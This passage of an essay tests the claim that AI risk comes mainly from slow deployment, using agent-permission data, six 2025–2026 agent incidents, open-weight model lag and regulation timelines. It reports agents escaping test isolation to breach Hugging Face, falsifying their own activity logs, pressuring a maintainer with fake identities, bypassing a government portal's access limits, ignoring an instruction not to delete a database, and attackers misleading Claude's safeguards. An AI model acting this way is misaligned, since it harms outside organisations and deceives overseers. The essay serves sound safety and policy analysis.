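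The rise from 20% to 40% may also overstate how much individual users changed. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. A user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 in that time. Such users may have been bolder than others from the start, in which case part of the rise came from less bold users dropping out, rather than from users changing with experience.

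The 20% is harder to reconcile with the access condition, because it means that people with little or no experience of the agent let it act without approval in one out of five early sessions. Some may have used other coding agents before, or confined Claude Code to a folder where it could do no damage. Others presumably just found the approval requests annoying.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as one search or one email) from customers who build their own agents on its models. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify each call from its context. Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the 73%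 is an upper bound. Some customers may have safeguards that Anthropic can't see, so the 80% could be too low.

Irreversible actions are rare, which is reassuring about the typical call, but they still amount to about 8,000 in every million. Reversibility is also an imperfect guide to harm. An agent that shows a patient's medical record to the wrong person changes nothing in the database, but the disclosure can't be undone.

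People supervised difficult work less than easy work. They were involved in 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. A complex task isn't necessarily dangerous, though, and approving each of several hundred steps is hardly practical.

Organisations seem to be more careful than individuals. Stein cites a survey of people who build and run agents in which 68% deployed them restrictively, typically allowing at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. But organisations do not always decide how AI is used. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* notes that some workers use AI where their firm has not formally adopted it. If a firm doesn't know that its workers are using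 an agent, it can't limit what the agent is allowed to do.

The design of tools makes it even harder to extend trust gradually. A hospital can let an agent book appointments but keep it out of the prescribing system, because these are separate permissions. An accountant who lets an agent use her web browser to collect invoices also gives it access to every other site where she is logged in, which may include the company's bank. General-purpose tools like this rose from 41% to 50% of downloads in Stein's data, and nearly all of those downloads were of tools that let agents take actions.

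Neither Stein nor Anthropic recorded when users first gave an agent a password or a bank card, so their data can't show how often people do this on the first day. The data do show that many users extend trust gradually, but far from all do. The access condition therefore describes most organisations accurately, but it isn't a barrier that every agent must pass before it can do serious damage.

### What a good record is worth

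Even a patient user can trust an agent too soon. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a paper whose coauthors include Kapoor and Narayanan proposes that developers measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Accuracy is how often an agent gets things right on average. Reliability also concerns whether it behaves the same way each time and fails in ways people can anticipate.

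A short trial can be informative about one agent but not about another with the same accuracy. For example, an agent that completes 95% of tasks correctly might always fail on invoices in foreign currencies, and its owner would soon learn to process those by hand. Another agent with the same accuracy might fail at random. It would have about a 60% chance of completing its first ten tasks without a mistake (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6), so its owner could easily conclude that it is ready for something more important.

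Ruling out rare failures takes a very long trial. If an agent fails independently with probability p on each task, the chance of completing n tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below one in 1,000, a user needs to see about 3,000 tasks without a failure. After 750 sessions, Claude Code's users approve actions automatically 40% of the time. Even if all 750 sessions went perfectly, a user could conclude with the same confidence only that fewer than about one session in 250 goes wrong. That conclusion also assumes that the tasks and the model stay the same.

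An agent that fails once in 200 tasks will look flawless to most people who try it for a month, so even people who mean to be sensible can end up letting it act with few restrictions.

### Why averages hide the permissive minority

Anthropic found that the median length of a turn in Claude Code was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled.

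Even the long turns don't show that a deployer is permissive, because an agent can safely spend an hour testing code on an isolated machine. The important question is how often the same deployers combine broad powers with weak oversight, which can't be calculated from separate averages. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions are irreversible and that about 20% come from agents with no visible safeguard. If the two were unrelated, about 1,600 actions in every million would be both irreversible and unguarded. The number would be zero if customers put safeguards on every agent that can do something irreversible, and 8,000 if only agents without safeguards took such actions.

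The 20% of early sessions with automatic approval is just as ambiguous. It could be that every new user approves automatically in one session out of five, when the task is trivial, or that one new user in five always does so, even when the agent has access to a company's live database. There would be many more permissive deployers in the second case.

Privacy rules can hide the rarest cases completely. Anthropic groups similar actions into clusters and, to protect customers, leaves out any cluster with too few of them. A dangerous use devised by only three customers would therefore not appear in the results. Anthropic also warns that its reassuring averages can obscure extreme cases.

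Ordinary surveys are usually too small to measure how common permissive deployers are if they are rare. If one organisation in 1,000 were a permissive deployer, McKinsey's 1,719 responses would probably include only one or two, with an 18% chance of none. The Census sample would include 1,200, more than the number of firms that produced an incident within five days in the model. The 117,000 firms that answered the Bureau's longer questionnaire would include about 117, enough for a rough estimate. But the Bureau asked those firms about business functions and tasks. To make the estimate, it would need to ask what an agent can do without a person's approval.

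Counting deployers would give better data than counting actions. A model supplier could report how many of its customers run agents that can move money or delete records without approval, and how long after first use each customer granted that power. It could also report how often customers reset an agent's permissions when the underlying model changes. These figures would test the access condition directly, and a supplier could publish them without identifying anyone. Banks could add the number of payments agents make, which Stein recommends tracking as a share of all transactions.

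In the AI as Normal Technology guide, Narayanan and Kapoor describe plans to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on standard tests, into an early warning system for agents that cross important capability thresholds. This would show when an agent had become able to do a consequential job, but not who was already using it for that job.

Some permissive deployers would not appear in any of these measurements. Someone who runs an agent on his own computer using a downloaded open-weight model sends no requests to a model supplier, and he is unlikely to call himself careless in a survey. Researchers will often learn about such an agent only after it has caused an incident.

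## Who was running the agents in the first serious incidents?

A survey of business adoption would miss most of the people who ran the agents in the first serious incidents. Of six documented cases from 2025 and 2026, a state-sponsored hacking group ran the agents in one and a private user in another. In the other four, AI developers or a government evaluator were testing agents that no customer depended on. The incidents were serious in the fairly weak sense that an agent broke into, damaged or tried to sabotage a system that mattered to someone. The accounts describe deleted records, stolen credentials and copied files, but no injuries.

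### An attacker and a private user

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. People chose about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that AI then did 80% to 90% of the work, with a person making perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. The group broke into a few of the targets and took private data. Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations.

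The group used a released product, so the case fits the premise that risk arises from deployment. But as with other misuse, slow adoption did not protect the victims. The group got past Claude's safeguards by misrepresenting the purpose of the work. Unreliability hampered the attackers, since Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as secret. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It is a smaller obstacle for a spy than for a hospital, because a spy with thirty targets can fail at most of them and still get useful information from the rest.

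The private user was Jason Lemkin, a software investor. In July 2025 he reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted the live database of an app he was building, although he had told it to make no more changes. The database held records on more than 1,000 business executives. Lemkin restored it, and Replit said it would keep development databases separate from live ones. The accident fits the slow-diffusion argument because the failure was visible, the person who ran the agent bore the loss, and the supplier made a correction. But Lemkin also behaved like a permissive deployer, since he had given a new agent the ability to delete data he needed.

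### Hugging Face

The largest incident began as a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to released models so that it could see the most the models could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an internal research model that the company never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a more restricted form, played a smaller part.

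The agents found flaws in a shared tool for installing software and used the tool to exchange messages and reach the internet. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI's offices to study what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

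From 11 to 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also used four accounts on four other online services, whose owners had nothing to do with the test. OpenAI (2026) first said the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they expected the scoring program to reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

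Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the company knew that an AI agent system had attacked it but not which model was involved. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, nine days after the first break-in. After Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, by contrast, it was immediately clear that the car was Uber's.

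OpenAI had several earlier opportunities to act. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing much the same, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. By 4 July, the agents had overloaded the installation tool and put it out of service. OpenAI removed the exposed credentials, closed the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents found a new way out the next day.

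This is a problem for the premise that minor failures lead to correction, because a company can fix each fault it sees without removing the cause of the next one. People noticed the early failures and repaired the tool, but the agents still tended to cheat on tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI later found that one of the training runs behind the research model had reinforced this kind of cheating.

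### Other tests that reached outsiders

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

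Each breach involved a different model. Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data, which Anthropic considers the most serious result. In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One of those systems belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic finds it somewhat encouraging that the newest of the three models behaved best, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

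The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) connected its agents to the internet on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Testers had switched off the developers' misuse filters for these runs. In 10 of them, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the person who approved changes, but that person refused. The behaviour started on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended every run within an hour of the alert.

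Anthropic's figures work out at one affected run in about 23,500, and AISI's at one in 12, a rate nearly 2,000 times higher. Anthropic counted successful breaches, while AISI included failed attempts. The conditions differed too. AISI's agents had open internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to think it couldn't succeed within the rules. A model therefore has no single incident rate to put into the formula for expected harm, because the rate depends heavily on what the deployer connects the agent to and asks it to do.

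Even Anthropic's low rate matters when a laboratory runs agents thousands of times. A firm that gave an agent one such task a day would take 64 years to reach 23,500 runs. METR reports that OpenAI's ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. An adoption survey would count the firm and the laboratory as one deployer each.

In the last case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine, as part of an internal evaluation that was not a hacking test. On 18 June 2026, the agent got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. When the portal denied it some of the information, the agent got around the restriction, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way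 too long’* reports that the non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names. The portal holds no individual patients' data.

OpenAI found the breach on 11 August while reviewing its models' behaviour. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public mailbox. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay but also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

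| Who ran the agents | When | Model | Access | Harm | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker: state-sponsored group | Detected September 2025 | Released | Internet and hacking tools | Private data taken from a few of about 30 targets | Anthropic banned the accounts |
| Individual: Jason Lemkin | July 2025 | Released | A live database | Records deleted, then restored | Lemkin noticed |
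| Developer: Anthropic | From April 2026 | Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 without their usual safeguards, and an internal model | Internet, by mistake | Three organisations breached | One agent stopped itself, and a software registry removed another's package |
| Developer: OpenAI (Medicare portal) | June 2026 | Under internal evaluation | Internet, for research | Non-public files opened, no patient records | Nobody noticed until August |
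| Developer: OpenAI (Hugging Face) | July 2026 | Mainly an internal model never meant for release | A tool for installing software | Credentials, code and limited private data taken | Hugging Face shut the agents out |
| Evaluator: AISI | July 2026 | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with filters off | Internet, on purpose | None found | A person refused the code, and AISI ended the runs |

### Does a test count as deployment?

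Whether the four tests contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that risks arise "primarily" from deployment depends on what deployment means.

If deployment means making a capability available to users, none of the four incidents involved one. The agents had no users, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was never going to have any outside OpenAI. Under that definition, the slow-diffusion argument's premise fails for these cases. AISI comes close to this conclusion in its report, warning that harm may arise from capable agents in internal research settings as well as from the misuse of public models.

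The premise holds under a wider definition, in which deploying an agent means running it in any way that lets it affect the outside world. All four tests were deployments in this sense. But deployment then begins with the first test that reaches the internet, before there is anything for others to adopt. The attack on Hugging Face would still have happened in July 2026 even if hospitals took 40 years to adopt agents or never adopted them.

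The wider definition also reduces the premise to the claim that risk arises when an agent affects the outside world. This is nearly trivial, because an agent can't harm outsiders any other way. The original premise was interesting because it linked risk to decisions that institutions make slowly, such as whether a hospital should let an agent order blood tests. The wider definition loses that link because it also covers a researcher's test of an agent, which can start in an afternoon.

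A definition that might seem more natural counts a test as deployment only if the tester chose to connect the agent to the internet. AISI made that choice, and OpenAI appears to have made it when it asked an agent to research Australian medical spending. Anthropic connected its agents by accident, and OpenAI had not given the ExploitGym agents direct internet access. Under this definition, two of the four cases would count as deployment, and the largest attack would not.

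Of the four cases, the Medicare one is the most relevant to everyday use. A journalist or a consultant might well ask an agent to find figures on public health spending, and would not expect it to break into anything. The agents in the other three tests had been asked to hack, so it is less surprising that they did, even if they chose the wrong targets. Nobody can tell from one case how often a released agent would do what the Medicare agent did, particularly as released agents have safeguards that test versions often lack.

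Narayanan and Kapoor's claim allows for exceptions because it includes the word "primarily". Millions of agents in ordinary use could eventually do far more total harm than a few laboratories' tests, and the four cases are no evidence against that. They are evidence against inferring that the first incident will come late because adoption is slow.

The incidents also show a gap in the access condition. Developers test a system to find out whether it is reliable, so they can't require a good record before testing it. In hacking tests, they also give it dangerous tasks and remove safeguards. At this stage, developers have to prevent harm by isolating the agents and monitoring what they do.

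Monitoring and the checks that machines were offline were both weaker than they should have been. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but it was not running on the tests that led to the attack. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch its exercise live. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had properly checked that the machines were offline. In these tests, organisations with exceptional expertise behaved in important respects like permissive deployers. The events of 2026 therefore provide some of the evidence about careless laboratories that the AI Futures Project's reply lacked.

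Slow adoption might still reduce this kind of risk indirectly. If customers bought less, developers would have less money for training and testing. But this effect would be slow and uncertain, and investors can fund their research long before customers do.

### Why the damage was small

The damage was modest by the standards of ordinary cybercrime. For comparison, Cyprus Mail lists earlier Australian breaches, including one at the prescription service MediSecure that exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people and one at the insurer Medibank that compromised the data of about 9.7 million. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal is not known to have seen any patient's record. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets, which many other developers build on.

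Several of the defences that worked were downstream, where Narayanan and Kapoor want them:

- Hugging Face's monitoring, which itself uses language models to sort alerts, revealed the attack.
- The public registry that hosted Mythos 5's malicious package removed it automatically after about an hour.
- In AISI's exercise, a reviewer turned down the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected another file opened it only in an isolated environment.
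- The Medicare portal kept statistics apart from patients' records, so an intruder could not get from one to the other simply by opening files.

Ordinary security did well in these cases, and most of these measures would have worked equally well against a human attacker, but the results were not consistent. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the breaches, and Claude had needed only basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier", so a tired reviewer might have accepted the code.

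Hugging Face's experience also suggests that slow diffusion may not always be safer. Its staff used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. They first tried leading commercial models, but the suppliers' safeguards blocked the work because the models could not distinguish investigators from attackers. They then switched to an open-weight model they could run themselves. A company slower to adopt AI might have taken longer to find the intruder. If attackers can adopt agents at once while most defenders take years, slow diffusion may increase the harm from each attack.

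The agents' aims also limited the damage. They were trying to pass a test and had no use for Hugging Face's money or its customers' secrets. According to OpenAI, the agents obtained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems within 13 hours of first running commands there. A criminal with the same access could have deleted or ransomed a great deal. The small losses are therefore much less reassuring about the agents' capabilities than about their aims.

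Both developers add that their usual safeguards would have helped. OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and controls from the public version of ChatGPT, and found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It estimates that its reasoning monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what Claude did. Both companies have an interest in saying so, but the claims are plausible, and they suggest that an ordinary customer's agent is much less dangerous than the same model in a hacking test. They also fit the normal-technology view that people can control agents with known methods if they use them. But the espionage group got past the safeguards on a released product, so these safeguards work better against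 accidents than against determined misuse.

### Who gets found out?

The table probably overstates the laboratories' share of incidents, because laboratories keep records of what their agents do. Anthropic could search 141,006 transcripts three months after the earliest breach. A small firm whose agent sends a customer list to the wrong address may have no transcript and no reason to tell anyone. The table lists no ordinary firm that suffered a loss while using an agent for its own work, but that absence reflects how cases become public at least as much as how often they occur. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers are even harder to find.

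Laboratories also do not always know about incidents in their own records until they search them. Anthropic found its breaches because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review that followed the Hugging Face attack. These reviews moved the date of the earliest known incident from July, when Hugging Face was attacked, to April. The observed onset of this kind of harm is the date of the earliest incident found so far, so further searches can only move it earlier.

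It is unclear how many more incidents there may be. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two laboratories' disclosures within nine days did not establish an industry pattern. AISI's exercise and the Medicare breach have since been added to the known cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, though that figure presumably includes many less serious than a break-in. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst of them.

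The count also depends on how incidents are classified. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents, and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is its entry on Anthropic's breaches. The entry treats the breaches as an incident because a malfunction directly caused unauthorised access. An AI system wrote this reasoning, which does not represent the OECD's official position. On this approach, a test can produce an incident just as a product can. A database that recorded only failures of released products would leave out four of the six cases in the table.

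Most of what is known about the four tests comes from the organisations that ran them. METR's investigation is the main exception, but it was limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at a short period in July. METR gives the formal period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts it read date from 7 July or later. It did not examine the incidents during training in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or OpenAI's response. Because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable.

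OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments. It also says it chose some of its wording partly out of concern that other companies might not invite investigators in at all if it treated OpenAI harshly.

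A LessWrong reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has. The comparison is apt because the board's investigators could establish what had gone wrong in Uber's self-driving unit without an invitation from Uber. However, government bodies are not always more open. AISI published a detailed account of its own failures but declined requests for interviews, according to Scientific American.

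### Did small failures come first?

Narayanan and Kapoor responded to these incidents in September 2026 by defending their continuity hypothesis, that rogue agents are discovered while they are still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they do.

OpenAI's experience in the two months before the attack fits the first half of this hypothesis. An agent left a note for other agents on 12 May, agents reached the internet on 26 May, they gained administrator access to the installation tool on 26 June, and they broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Each step was more serious than the one before. The agents' messages and written reasoning were explicit enough for investigators to reconstruct most of what happened.

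Some agents tried to hide what they had done. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions because they expected the scoring program to read those records. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. In AISI's exercise, an agent edited its earlier public activity to look harmless after someone challenged its code. These attempts were clumsy, and investigators caught them. But records that an agent can alter are weaker evidence of good behaviour, and investigators cannot know how many alterations they missed.

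The hypothesis also requires someone to notice a small failure and understand its importance. An OpenAI team saw the agents exchanging messages in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant those messages were. The Medicare breach happened during those six weeks, and nobody at OpenAI or in the Australian government noticed it at the time.

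## How much time does slow adoption give institutions, and do they use it?

Extra time reduces harm only if institutions use it. OpenAI failed to use the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Some of the work institutions need to do also takes much longer than the rest.

Laws are among the slowest responses. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the act's duties for high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027. Staff training is also slow, which is one reason hospitals often need three to five years before they can use a new diagnostic system. Suppliers can make a product safer more quickly, since one update can reach every customer.

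Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that serious software flaws found by its Mythos Preview model take two weeks to fix on average. Users then have to install the fix. By convention, people who find a flaw keep the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a fix comes out if that is sooner, so that users can update before attackers learn of it. Four months is therefore long enough for a well-staffed software company to fix a known flaw, but far too short to pass a law or retrain a hospital's staff.

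### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to use the time to build resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare resilience with three other approaches to governing a new technology. They argue that risk analysis and precaution suit AI badly because its risks are hard to identify before people use it. They think liability works better, but it can be hard to prove what caused a harm, and the fear of lawsuits may discourage useful development.

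Resilience also has to cope with sudden changes. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the release of a powerful open-weight model. Their policy therefore depends less on slow diffusion than their economic forecast does. They sort the measures into four groups:

- Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
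- Building capacity, through research funding, transparency rules for developers and more technical expertise in government.
- Defending against specific risks, with early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for defenders to adopt AI.
- Spreading power, by encouraging competition and open model releases and by having several regulators rather than one.

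They expect the first three groups to help however AI develops. The fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

The main alternative is nonproliferation, which limits how many people can obtain powerful AI. Governments could restrict chip exports, require licences to build advanced models or ban open-weight releases. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this can work, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread, criminals can ignore licences and costs keep falling. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a projection that the cost of training a model of a given ability will fall by a factor of about 1,000 in five years, or roughly fourfold each year. If so, a rule aimed at the most expensive training runs would soon miss models that were once among the most dangerous.

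They also think restriction creates new dangers. If most products relied on a few permitted models, one flaw could affect all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Policymakers who trusted the restrictions might also neglect downstream defences, and would then be unprepared if a model leaked.

These are good arguments against relying on permanent restriction. They are weaker against holding a model back for a few months, because a temporary restriction only has to last until defenders have made their repairs.

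### How long before attackers catch up?

Slow adoption by hospitals does not delay attackers. An attacker who needs an open-weight model has to wait for such models to catch up with closed ones, whose developers control access.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that this lag had averaged four months since January, based on an index that combines many tests. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on this index when it was released in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5.

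The UK AI Security Institute tested hacking separately, because a general index shows little about it. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

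The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how often an attack on a real company would succeed. The institute also says its methods probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly. It describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, since they can use the best closed models to find weaknesses before attackers get equally good models without safeguards.

Later measurements don't show the lag steadily shrinking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its cyber index, was 6 to 7 months behind. The Decoder reported that a joint British and American evaluation found another Chinese model, Kimi K3, well behind the leading US models on offensive tasks.

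But an attacker may not need the skills in which open-weight models are weakest. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, but trailed both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. Its developer, Z.ai, published these scores itself. If they are accurate, the lag had disappeared for finding known flaws but not for exploiting them.

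| Who might cause harm | What delays them | Time for others to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| A cautious hospital | Approval, testing and training | Years |
| A permissive deployer | Little, once a product is on sale | Almost none |
| An attacker using a closed model | The developer's safeguards | Until he gets past them |
| An attacker using an open-weight model | The lag behind closed models | About 4 to 7 months |
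| A developer testing its own model | Its own precautions | None after release, because the tests come first |

Only the hospital's delay comes from slow diffusion.

### Holding back the strongest models

Limited release can give defenders more time. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it believed no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It wanted the partners to find and fix flaws before others obtained a model with similar abilities.

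OpenAI, a rival developer, made GPT-5.5 available through its programming interface on 23 April, according to Epoch AI's table of models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of the UK institute's multi-step attack simulations. The partners' advantage over ordinary customers therefore lasted only weeks on some tasks. They kept more of their advantage over attackers, who still had to get past OpenAI's safeguards.

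That remaining advantage ends when an open-weight model is good enough for the attacker's purpose. A lag of 4 to 7 months would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Catching up may take longer. If Epoch AI counted back from GLM-5.3's announcement in August, that model was at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. But a weaker model can still be dangerous if it finds an unrepaired flaw. After the release of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, the blogger jyn argued that cheap models capable of dangerous hacking were now available to anyone.

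Z.ai also limited release at first, delaying GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Writing one serious fix takes that long on average, which leaves no time to install it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with OpenAI's and Anthropic's standing requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models.

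A standing requirement also lets a developer withdraw access if something goes wrong. UK AISI points out that a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded, and that users can remove the safeguards from their copies. So the effect of Z.ai's choice depended almost entirely on what its partners did in those two weeks.

### Rules arrive late, and pauses come after harm

Legislatures are moving much more slowly. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI uses, such as hiring and medical devices, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). New York's RAISE Act, for developers of the most advanced models, is due to take effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Illinois is due to require audits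 from 2028. Any of these dates could change again.

If open-weight models trail the best closed models by four months, as Epoch AI estimates, an open-weight model should match the best closed model of July 2026 by late that year, about a year before the first of the postponed EU duties applies. Postponing the duties matters less for hospitals and employers that adopt AI slowly, and lawmakers could use the time to write better rules. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that calling a whole field high-risk can be a mistake, since an insurer might use AI both to read scanned forms and to reject claims. But even if the duties applied today, they would do little to stop a criminal using a downloaded model.

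Some newer policies also leave out open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models. The framework reportedly does not cover open models so far.

AI labs moved faster than legislatures, but their main pauses came after incidents. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. Anthropic then said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training and most other tool-using work with its most capable models after further incidents, the Associated Press reported that month.

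OpenAI apparently made one decision early enough. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. If the slow-diffusion argument is right, we would expect companies to behave this way, but shelving a release doesn't protect outsiders whom an agent might reach during the tests.

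Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of successful regulation, the circuit breakers introduced after the Flash Crash of May 2010, was also a response to harm. The US Securities and Exchange Commission approved trading pauses for individual shares in June, about five weeks later. The harm was fairly limited, because share prices recovered most of their losses on the day of the crash.

Circuit breakers suit trading because an exchange can stop all traders at once, including the most reckless. A laboratory can stop its own agents in a similar way, and a company that runs a closed model can cut off its customers. But nobody can stop all the copies of an open-weight model running on private computers at once, so a rule written five weeks after an attack might do little to prevent the next one.

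### Defenders are slow adopters too

A hospital that adopts agents late will probably adopt AI-based defences late too. The Next Web quotes Papadatos, a critic of open releases, as saying that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. If so, the long approval process that protects patients from a hospital's own agents also makes the hospital less able to stop agents used by attackers.

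Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can search their own systems for flaws and repair them before an attacker arrives. Google, for instance, built language models into the tools it uses to test open-source software. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to encourage defenders to adopt AI and to make it widely available for defense. Regulation can also increase adoption. After the US Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones in 2016, the number of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly.

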